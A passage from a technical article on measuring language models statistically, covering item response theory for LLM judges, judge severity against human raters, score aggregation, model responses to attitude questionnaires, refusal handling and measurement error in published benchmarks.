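Estimating this effect requires at least two judges, or some human scores. With only one judge, the data can't show how much of a text's high average comes from its quality and how much comes from the judge's preference.

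### Seven judges and four versions of a prompt

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the graded response model to seven judge models from four families. The researchers used four versions of each judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each judge scored the same texts or images under all four versions at temperature 0. For each judge and criterion, the researchers fitted one model in which the versions shared the same latent qualities but each had its own discrimination and thresholds.

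They derived two measures from each fit. For prompt consistency, they grouped the texts by the score they received under one version, calculated the variance of estimated quality within each group and averaged it. They then divided the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean, and treated values below 0.10 as acceptable. The second measure, marginal reliability, is

variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average posterior variance)

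and the researchers treated values above .7 as acceptable.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. Judges were much more sensitive to trivial edits when rating images, where the prompt consistency measure ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, than when rating text, where it was mostly below 0.30. Marginal reliability, however, was higher for images (0.80 to 0.96) than for ratings of whether a line of dialogue was understandable (0.34 to 0.53).

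The paper also reports that larger models were more consistent on text, though its detailed results don't support this as a general rule. The larger of the two Qwen3 models had the better value on all four criteria for news summaries, but on only 7 of the 14 text criteria overall.

The consistency measure can also miss important changes. If one version of the prompt lowered every score by one point, the groups of texts and the variance within them would stay the same. The measure would be zero, its best possible value, although every score had changed. The measure is also calculated from only four numbers. If the four versions are a random sample of possible edits and their values are roughly normal, an observed 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.37.

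Marginal reliability has a different weakness. The four versions are nearly identical, so the model counts a judge's lasting preferences as quality. In the image results, for example, the judges' scores had high marginal reliability but almost no correlation with human scores.

### Reliability depends on the texts

The researchers consider a model fundamentally unfit for judging if its marginal reliability is below .7. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the scored texts differ in quality.

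Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each paired with a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of checklist points. Zhu then calculated KR-20, an older reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers. It was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The close match is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in certain answers, which raised the coefficient above the value of about .47 that independent errors at the same rates would have given.

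In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed. Each answer had its own probability of covering a checklist point, drawn uniformly from a range centred on 0.5.

| Width of the range | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .007 | .098 | .317 | .522 | .679 |

Two formulas closely reproduce these values. If w is the width of the range and e the error rate, the correlation between two checklist points is r = (1 − 2e)²w²/3, and KR-20 for ten points is 10r/(1 + 9r). Both the judge and the answers affect r, so KR-20 alone can't distinguish judge errors from similarity among the answers. In the simulation, a judge with a 20% error rate on varied answers had a KR-20 of .457, and one with a 10% error rate on more similar answers had .451.

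The same objection applies to the graded response model, which usually fixes the standard deviation of quality at 1 in each set of texts. Judge S has a discrimination of 2 on one set. On another set, where the standard deviation of quality is a quarter as large, the model stretches the scale by a factor of four, and the same judge's discrimination becomes 0.5. With four independent scores per text, the judge's marginal reliability falls from about .8 to about .2.

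The rating scale also affects reliability. In the seven-judge study, marginal reliability rose from .57–.87 to .90–.95 when a five-point scale replaced a three-point one for three dialogue criteria. GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness rose from .57 to .95. The model's capability can't have changed, so the original .57 was a poor basis for rejecting it as a judge.

Rerunning the judge does not solve the problem. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave each answer the same score in both runs, so the reliability between runs was exactly 1. Any judge that repeats itself perfectly gets this value, even if all its scores are wrong.

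Some of the seven-judge study's findings still hold. Its comparisons between judges on the same criterion keep the texts and the scale constant, so a lower marginal reliability shows that a judge's scores separated those texts less consistently. The study also gives good evidence that small edits can change how some judges sort texts, and that evaluators need to check this for each task. However, the cutoff of .7 is not a valid test of capability. To judge accuracy, Zhu recommends comparing verdicts with correct labels and also calculating any reliability coefficient on those labels. An evaluator without labels can still vary the prompt and report the prompt's variance component in score units rather than as a ratio to the spread of the texts.

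A panel of judges can also be very consistent without agreeing with people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the scores that 17 language models and eight people gave to 1,600 news summaries. The panel of models had a reliability of .948, compared with .859 for the people, but the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only .37. Panel size explains much of the difference in reliability, since the standard formula for changing the number of raters gives about .90 for eight such models. Agreement was higher between the seven larger models and the three expert raters, with a rank correlation of .69.

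### Severity compared with people

Sachdeva and Boudol measured the severity of nine language models on a scale set by human raters. A more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. The scale came from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated with ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity from its ratings of 70 comments.

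All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged hateful content more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, with a severity of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, with −1.27. Compared with a rater with a severity of 0, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories were about 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4 and 3.6 times as high for Llama. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation .52).

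A single severity value hides a model's opposite tendencies on different questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction between model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but they were generally less likely than their overall severity predicts to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people said it was dehumanising, compared with 22% of models. Correcting the models' ratings with one constant would therefore make them more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

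Putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last also made most models more severe, significantly so for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful category were 1.84 times as high in the original question order as in the reversed one.

These estimates are probably less precise than their standard errors imply. Each model answered all ten questions in a single reply, so an early answer could influence later ones, but the analysis treats them as locally independent. When the researchers asked the questions one at a time, the estimated severity of MiniMax M2.5 fell from −0.40 to −1.03. The models' ranking was more stable, with a rank correlation of .85 between the two methods. The study also took only one sample per comment, so it can't separate a model's lasting reaction to a comment from random variation.

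### Weighting judges by discrimination

AGORA uses the graded response model to combine several judges' scores into one score per text, without human labels. It estimates each judge's discrimination and thresholds for each criterion, such as coherence or relevance. It also estimates the correlations between criteria, so coherence scores can improve the estimate of relevance. A judge's weight is approximately its discrimination squared, times a factor that depends on how close the text's quality is to the judge's thresholds.

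Ahn tested the method with 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten language models, and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings. The table shows results for samples of 50 texts and for all the texts in three collections: news summaries (SummEval), dialogue (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22).

| | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
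|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Trimmed mean | .536 | .558 | .718 | .705 | .439 | .438 |
| Equal discrimination | .527 | .551 | .713 | .703 | .445 | .435 |
| Free discrimination | .540 | .564 | .723 | .718 | .450 | .439 |
| Full AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |

Free discrimination consistently but slightly increased the correlation, by .004 to .015, over a version with separate thresholds but equal discrimination. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest score for each text, came within .01 of the full method on news summaries. Ahn reports that AGORA beat the plain mean in at least 95% of panels on every collection, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. Those p-values overstate the evidence that the result would hold for new judges and texts, because all the panels came from the same ten models and scored the same collections.

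Weighting has no advantage over the mean if all the judges are equally reliable, and its advantage grows roughly with the square of the relative variation in their reliability. Ahn gives an example of five judges whose scores have correlations of .4, .5, .6, .7 and .8 with true quality. The best possible weights would produce a combined score whose squared correlation with quality is .793, compared with .744 for the mean. But the analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy by more than weighting improves it. In simulations of this example, AGORA beat the mean in 47% of data sets with 25 texts and 96% with 100.

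Treating the scale as ordered helps by keeping the number of parameters low. On a five-point scale, AGORA needs five parameters per judge for each criterion. The older Dawid–Skene method needs 20 because it estimates a full table of how often a judge gives each score to texts in each true category. For news summaries, Dawid–Skene's correlation was .031 lower than AGORA's with 50 texts but only .007 lower with all 1,600.

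AGORA estimates a judge's discrimination from its agreement with the other judges, so the weights can be distorted when local independence fails. Suppose that three judges' scores each correlate .6 with true quality, but two of the judges also share errors, and their scores correlate .66 with each other and .36 with the third judge's. A model that assumes local independence would estimate that the two similar judges' scores correlate .81 with quality and the third judge's only .44. It would give the third judge less than a quarter of the weight of each of the others, when the best weight would be about one and a half times theirs.

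Ahn found that AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of panels that contained two judges from the same family. This is reassuring about those pairs, but it doesn't show that the weights were right. Ahn also warns that the method inherits any bias that all the judges share.

### Few models, unused categories and separate scales

Evaluations often include too few language models to estimate the properties of each question. The next table gives standard errors for a right-or-wrong question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which each model answers once. The calculation assumes that the evaluator already knows every model's ability and that abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The standard errors come from a large-sample formula, so those for five models are only a rough guide.

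| Language models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 17 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With 17 models, it is hard to distinguish a question with a discrimination of 1 from one with a discrimination of 0 or 2. Cong and colleagues therefore gave all the students' answers the same discrimination in their grading study. When they fitted the model to random halves of the data, the graders' estimated abilities correlated at .99 or higher between halves, because each grader had marked many answers. The estimated difficulties of the answers correlated at only about .79, because each estimate relied on eight or nine graders.

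Drawing more samples from each model reduces chance variation but doesn't add models, so the estimate of a question's discrimination still depends on how 17 models happen to differ. Partially pooling discriminations across questions can stabilise the estimates. The problem is smaller when judges are the items and hundreds of texts are the respondents, as in AGORA, because each judge's discrimination is estimated from hundreds of scores.

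A judge's estimated discrimination can also grow without limit if the judge's scores sort the texts perfectly, which is most likely with few texts. AGORA adds a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. In a Bayesian model, the prior keeps it finite, and the choice of prior can then have a large effect on that judge's weight.

Unused categories leave some thresholds without data. If a judge never gives a 1 or a 2, its scores only loosely limit how bad a text would have to be to get either score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* drops the unused categories and compares the estimated qualities instead of the thresholds. The analyst can also keep the categories and rely on a prior, or merge neighbouring ones. Merging is risky in a safety evaluation if it combines a rare 5 with a more common 4.

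In a Rasch model, a rarely used category can make two thresholds appear in the wrong order. If a three-point scale has thresholds of 1 and −1, a text of quality 0 gets the middle score only 16% of the time and each extreme score 42% of the time, and no level of quality makes the middle score the most probable. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds in the language models' answers about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The language models still agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's α of .76), so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. The graded response model can't show such disorder, because its thresholds are always in order.

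Separate fits also produce separate scales. When judges score different batches of texts, the evaluator can compare their severities only if the batches share some texts or are linked in some other way.

This problem affects the seven-judge study's comparison of judges with people. The researchers fitted a separate model to each judge's ratings and to the human ratings, setting quality to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 each time. They then measured the distance between the judge and human distributions of estimated quality, and suggest that a large distance can indicate a lenient or strict judge. But if a judge scored every text exactly one point below the human rating, the thresholds would absorb the whole difference in severity, so the texts' estimated qualities would be the same in both models and the distance would be zero.

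Sachdeva and Boudol avoided this in their severity estimates by fixing the human scale first. They also built a scale from the models' answers alone, and the two scales ranked 5,990 comments similarly (rank correlation .92). But to compare the difficulty of individual questions, they aligned the scales on a single question about sentiment. If models and people use that question differently, every other comparison shifts by the same amount. Several linking questions would let the evaluator check whether they all imply the same shift.

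## Attitude and value questionnaires answered by language models

A language model can also fill in a questionnaire itself, for instance by rating its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. This removes the judge. The latent scale in a harm evaluation describes a text that people can read and assess, whereas here it would describe an attitude of the model, which evaluators can only infer from its answers and behaviour.

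Suppose one model answers 3 in every sample and another answers 1 and 5 equally often, so that both have a mean of 3. The first model may be neutral, or it may choose the middle option whatever the statement. The second may reproduce the answers of a divided public, or respond to something unrelated to the statement. More samples of the same prompt would measure the two response distributions more precisely, but the evaluator has to change the question to find out what explains them.

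### What would count as an attitude

A model can be said to have an attitude to the extent that one position predicts its answers across changes that shouldn't affect that position. If a model agrees that petrol taxes should rise, it should still agree when the evaluator samples again, rewords the instruction or reverses the order of the answer options. It should also disagree with a reverse-worded statement, such as "petrol taxes should not rise".

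The table shows how five kinds of model would answer both statements, with the options listed from 1 to 5 (low first) or from 5 to 1 (high first). The last column scores the reverse-worded statement as 6 minus the answer, so a high score always means support for the tax.

| Response pattern | Statement, low first | Statement, high first | Reversed, low first | Reversed, high first | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
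| Supports the tax | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Picks the first option listed | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Picks the middle option | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks 1 or 5 at random | 1 or 5 | 1 or 5 | 1 or 5 | 1 or 5 | 3 |

Four of the five patterns have the same mean. The balanced design keeps the two response habits from looking like support or opposition, but the habits are visible only in the separate columns. An evaluator who shuffled the order of the options and pooled the answers couldn't distinguish the model that picks the first option from the one that answers at random.

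*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reverses the order of the answer options for half of its samples for this reason. With a model of about 3.5 billion parameters, the reversal moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing the two orders balances the average, but with a shift that large, the average doesn't describe either set of answers well.

### Reverse-worded statements and response bias

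Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this reasoning into a measurement model. The answer of respondent i to item j is

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the trait and b_i the response bias, a tendency towards high or low answers whatever the item asks. The sign k_j is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and R the average to the reverse-worded items, the estimates are

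θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. An evaluator who also varies the order of the options can add a third term for order, because the four columns of the table are enough to separate trait, bias and order.

Across respondents, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Their correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive in the opposite case. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variance.

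Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models at temperature 0, one item at a time, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. Bias therefore accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance among people and 81% to 90% among models. Five models each answered every item with the same number.

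These percentages describe differences between models. If every model had the same strong trait, the trait variance would be near zero and the share due to bias would be near 100%, even though the trait was real. Most of the trait estimates here were close to the midpoint, so the models did not share a strong trait.

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues studied 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking and found that the average correlation between items fell steeply as the proportion of reverse-worded items rose (r = −.95). Cronbach's α, the general form of KR-20, was between .85 and .96 where almost no items were reversed, but −.52 on one balanced task. The pattern held when they flipped the answer options and when they read token probabilities instead of generated answers.

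A model could also disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because it denies having feelings. That would be consistent with the content of the items, but the formula would count it as bias. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found some support for this reading. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with this component, and socially desirable items more negatively. But six such properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in those correlations. Meyer and colleagues also found that models prefer a particular label or position when choosing between lotteries, a bias that denying feelings can't explain.

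The formulas treat answers as distances, so they can give wrong estimates near the ends of the scale. With a trait of 5 and a bias of 1, the model above predicts answers of 6 and 2. The scale stops at 5, so the recorded answers are 5 and 2, which give estimates of 4.5 for the trait and 0.5 for the bias. An ordinal version avoids this problem by putting the trait, bias and order terms into the latent position of a cumulative model.

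### Repetition, rewording and behaviour

Giving the same answer to a repeated question is weak evidence of an attitude. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to duplicate personality items about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model. A third model, Scout, answered duplicates more consistently than people did, but it also endorsed opposing statements more often than they did.

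In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, with five random seeds each, and counted how many answers stayed the same after several changes to the questionnaires. Changing the final colon of the prompt to a question mark left at least 75% of answers unchanged for most models. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who took both versions.

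Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the sexism test stayed the same, about the share expected from choosing at random among the test's six options. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism test. Some of these changes are sampling noise, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation change is a rough control for that noise, and the comparison suggests that option order matters much more for most models.

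The study also compared test scores with behaviour, such as the language of reference letters that models wrote for men and women. Sexism scores correlated negatively with sexism in the letters, so models with lower scores did not write less sexist ones. Scores on the sexism and racism tests correlated with each other (.47), as they do in people. With only 17 models, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to .78, and a shared response bias could produce some of the correlation. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, a stable answer may be better evidence of how a model handles such questions than of how it will act.

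### Sampling noise, prompt noise and differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ask whether language models' questionnaire answers are stable enough to place the models on a cultural map. The Inglehart–Welzel map positions countries along two dimensions using survey questions on topics such as happiness, trust, religion and abortion. Nguyen and Ahmad put ten of these questions to 12 models. Each model answered every question once under each of 30 prompt variants (three tones with ten wordings each) and ten times under one fixed prompt with different random seeds.

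For each pair of model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture

The numerator is the standard deviation across the ten seeds plus the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. Despite its name, σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' mean answers to the question, so it measures differences between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs with enough answers (42%), with a median of 0.87. Reliability didn't simply follow size or price. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on only two for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. All ten models that could be placed on the map under the standard tone fell in its self-expressive half, as earlier work had found.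 The models' general region is therefore much better established than any model's exact position.

The 42% probably overstates the noise. For the open-weight models, the study measured sampling noise at temperature 1 and prompt noise at temperature 0. Sampling noise at temperature 1 can reappear as differences between prompts at temperature 0, as in the earlier example of a judge with two prompts, so the numerator can include the same uncertainty twice. For that judge, the two standard deviations would add up to .99, although the total is .50 at either temperature. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered at their default temperatures throughout, so their prompt component already contains sampling noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the numerator instead undercounts the noise, because the study's settings made sampling noise zero on every question.

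Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the ratio describes a single answer, so their advice to exclude every question with a ratio above 1 is too strict for averages. If prompt noise is as large as the differences between models, an average over 30 independent wordings has a standard error of 1/√30 ≈ 0.18 times those differences. Thirty variants in three tones are less informative than 30 independent wordings, but far more informative than one.

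A model with random effects avoids the double counting. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fits crossed random effects for prompts and item pairs to language models' repeated choices. In its estimates, prompts typically account for 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates and item pairs for 3% to 43%, with sampling noise as a separate component.

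### An ordinal regression of value ratings

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a Bayesian cumulative model to compare Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do. The respondent rates each person from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). The regression is

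P(rating ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(τ_k − η)

η = β₁SelfT + β₂SelfE + β₃Cons + β₄ChatGPT + β₅DeepSeek + β₆(DeepSeek × SelfT) + β₇(DeepSeek × SelfE)

SelfT marks items about self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), SelfE marks items about self-enhancement (power and achievement), and Cons marks items about conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Gemini's ratings of items about openness to change are the reference.

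| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 1.27 | 0.67 to 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.49 | −1.13 to 0.12 |
| Conservation | 0.00 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| ChatGPT | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | −0.38 | −0.92 to 0.19 |
| DeepSeek × self-transcendence | 0.35 | −0.71 to 1.40 |
| DeepSeek × self-enhancement | −2.08 | −5.28 to −0.10 |

All three models rated self-transcendence highly. Segerer had expected DeepSeek to rate it higher than the others did and found no clear evidence of that, but DeepSeek did rate self-enhancement lower. With the published thresholds, the estimates imply that DeepSeek gives a self-enhancement item the lowest rating 93% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemini and 42% for ChatGPT. Varying only the last coefficient across its interval gives DeepSeek figures from 65% to almost 100%. The interval is wide because ratings at the bottom of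 the scale barely limit how low a latent effect could be, and the study used an uninformative prior.

The regression has no random effects for items or runs, so it treats all ratings as independent. Segerer doesn't state how many times each model answered. Only seven of the 40 descriptions concern power or achievement, so the finding about DeepSeek depends on seven items, however often the models rated them. Random effects for items and for each combination of model and item would show whether the finding extends beyond those seven.

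ChatGPT's higher ratings are also hard to interpret. The questionnaire has no reverse-worded items, so a general tendency to give high ratings would produce the same coefficient. This problem affects the self-enhancement result less, because comparing DeepSeek's ratings of different values cancels most of any such tendency.

When asked about impressing others, DeepSeek gave the explanation that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Its low ratings may therefore reflect this denial of having goals rather than a low regard for achievement. Segerer notes this possibility, which weakens the paper's link between the ratings and collectivist culture.

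### Refusals and unusable answers

DeepSeek turned that objection into a rating of 1, but other models decline to choose a category. Many analyses drop such replies, which does little harm if the missing answers are few and unrelated to the content. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than .001.

Refusals are rarely random, so averaging only the answers a model gives can bias its mean score. Suppose a model would average 2 on a questionnaire's five contentious items and 4 on its five mild ones if it never refused, for an overall mean of 3. With 20 samples per item, it refuses 80% of the time on the contentious items and never on the mild ones. This leaves 20 answers averaging 2 and 100 averaging 4, so the pooled mean is 3.67. Averaging within each item first brings the mean back to 3, as long as refusals within an item don't depend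 on the answer the model was about to give. If the model always refuses the contentious items, they have no answers to average, and the mean is 4 with either method.

In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. The researchers left its noise on those questions undefined, because a standard deviation of zero would have made a model that never answered look perfectly stable.

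Analyzing only complete questionnaires can remove most of the sample. On one coping questionnaire, only two of Plisiecki and colleagues' 50 models answered every item. The share of missing answers also depended on the instructions, at 7.1% when the prompt left the respondent's identity open and 3.1% with instructions to answer as a typical human. Dropping missing answers therefore means comparing different sets of answers across the two conditions.

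Replacing refusals with the scale's midpoint is no better, because it treats a refusal as a neutral opinion. It also assumes that the model has an unstated answer. A person who skips a question about abortion probably has an opinion, but a model that refuses in every sample may have no answer other than the refusal.

A two-stage model treats refusing as an outcome in its own right:

P(rating k) = P(answers) × P(rating k | answers)

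In a two-stage model, the first stage is a logistic regression for whether the language model answers, and the second is an ordinal model for its rating if it does. Both stages can include item and prompt effects. If items with many refusals also tend to get low ratings, the analyst can let the item effects of the two stages correlate, so that refusals help estimate the ratings of items with few answers. For an item that the language model always refuses, the estimated rating depends entirely on the assumption that these effects are correlated.

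The simpler alternative is to add refusal as an extra category in a multinomial model. If 20 samples contain 12 refusals, six 4s and two 5s, the language model agrees in 40% of all samples and in every sample where it answers. A report should give both figures. The multinomial model doesn't require placing refusal on the rating scale, but it ignores the order of the ratings. It can also put formatting errors in a separate category, since they may have different causes from refusals.

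Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted a two-stage model to 105 political statements, using item response theory at both stages. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each that they had trained themselves. Every model responded to each statement 105 times in free text, and another language model classified the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The probability of not answering is

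P(no answer) = e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's tendency to avoid answering and α and β are the discrimination and difficulty of the statement. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which can't give a valid probability.) The second stage fits an adjacent-category model with its own latent trait, from left to right, to the remaining responses.

ChatGPT avoided answering 92.55% of the time and the original Llama model 55.02%, compared with 0.4% to 13% for the partisan versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested. The results are good evidence that these two models usually avoided taking sides when they could, and that questionnaires without a way to decline would have hidden this. They are weaker evidence of which way the models lean when they do answer. ChatGPT's position on the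 left–right scale comes from only about 820 of its 11,025 responses, probably concentrated on certain statements.

The analysis also treats the 105 runs of each model as separate respondents, giving 630 respondents from six models. Runs of the same model share its response tendencies, so the item parameter estimates look more precise than they are for any new model.

### Token probabilities and sampled answers

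Many researchers skip sampling and read the answer from the probabilities of the model's next token. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for ratings from 0 to 5, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) for the four answer options of the Political Compass test. The method takes the probability of each valid option and divides by their sum:

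p_k = P(token k) / Σ P(token j)

If a model always replies with a single digit, using its token probabilities leaves no sampling noise. With sampled answers, the standard error of a category's share can reach .16 with 10 samples and .035 with 200. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses token probabilities when the provider reveals them and 10 samples when it doesn't. A rating with a probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of sets of 10 samples, so some models' answers will look less varied merely because of how the study measured them.

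The two methods give different results when the model's reply starts with something other than a valid option. Suppose the first token is "4" with probability .015, "2" with probability .005 and "I" with probability .98, as the start of "I can't take a position". If the probabilities of the two valid options are rescaled to sum to 1, the model appears to choose 4 in 75% of cases and 2 in 25%. Sampling would show that it declines 98% of the time. An evaluator who uses token probabilities should therefore also report the total probability of the valid options before rescaling. Some providers return only the 20 most probable tokens, so that total may be incomplete.

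*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of obtaining answers, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models that played American and German survey respondents. The study presented the answer options in four formats, with or without letter labels and in the original or reversed order, and measured whether the model chose the same option each time. The table gives Fleiss's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

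| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | .34 | .23 | .27 |
| First token, valid options only | .07 | .15 | .53 |
| Generated choice, valid options only | .18 | .49 | .74 |
| Free text, then classification | .20 | .54 | .76 |

For the larger models, generated answers were much more stable than token probabilities and better matched the answers of real respondents. The smallest models were unstable with every method. The figures leave out settings with more than 10% invalid answers, which were more common with token probabilities, so the first row covers a selected set of cases. Restricting a model to valid options also prevents it from refusing, so a stable choice may come from a model that would otherwise have refused.

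Researchers can also ask a model to state a probability for every option. Ahnert and colleagues found that these stated distributions matched those of human groups particularly well. But they predict other people's answers, and may not match how often the model itself gives each answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* is about this gap. To describe the model's own answers, an evaluator can use token probabilities if nearly all the probability falls on valid options and sampled answers give similar shares. Otherwise, the sampled answers, including refusals, are a better record of what users would see.

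## Published evaluations reanalysed

Most published evaluations report either a single score or an interval that covers only the choice of items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing surveys 13 well-known benchmarks and annotation studies. MMLU, MT-Bench and SWE-bench report no interval. Chatbot Arena and three others report intervals that leave out variation between prompts and judges.

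Messing applies generalizability theory to several such evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". With N items, P prompts and J judges, the main terms are

Var(mean) = σ_item²/N + σ_prompt²/P + σ_judge²/J + σ_item×judge²/(NJ) + σ_prompt×judge²/(PJ) + smaller terms

Items and prompts are random effects. Judges are fixed, but the formula still adds a term for the differences between them.

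### Safety verdicts on AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium with which Messing is affiliated. Messing took 36 public requests from AILuminate and four language models' responses to each, then dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judge models each labelled every response safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five prompts and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts, about 94% of them "safe".

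An evaluator with one verdict per response would normally report a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/141) = 0.020. Messing's variance components imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the same design, because another judge or prompt could have given a different safe rate. The full design reduces the standard error to 0.019, and a design with three prompts, three judges and no repeats gives one almost as small.

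The next table shows where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Messing reports the last column and the single-verdict shares for judges and repeats. The other single-verdict shares are approximations calculated from the formula.

| Source | Number averaged over | Share of variance, single verdict | Share of variance, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 0.8% | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 141 | 18% | 20.8% |
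| Item-by-judge | 423 | 44% | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 15 | 1% | 12.4% |
| Repeated calls | 50,760 | 21% | under 0.5% |

A judge's overall severity has little effect on a single verdict. The standard deviation of the judges' safe rates is only about 2 percentage points, and disagreement about particular responses is far larger. Severity matters relatively more in the average over all verdicts, because it is averaged over only three judges, while the disagreement is averaged over 423 combinations of response and judge.

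The reanalysis widens the interval around the safe rate but does not change the rate. Because it pools the four models' responses, it does not show whether their ranking would change.

### How far to trust the safety result

The 43.8% depends on which judges the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. If the conclusions are only about these three, their differences in severity add no uncertainty to the panel's average. Removing the term for these differences lowers the standard error from 0.019 to 0.014. Messing acknowledges that the intervals are too wide for a fixed panel, and in simulations they contained such a panel's average 99% to 100% of the time.

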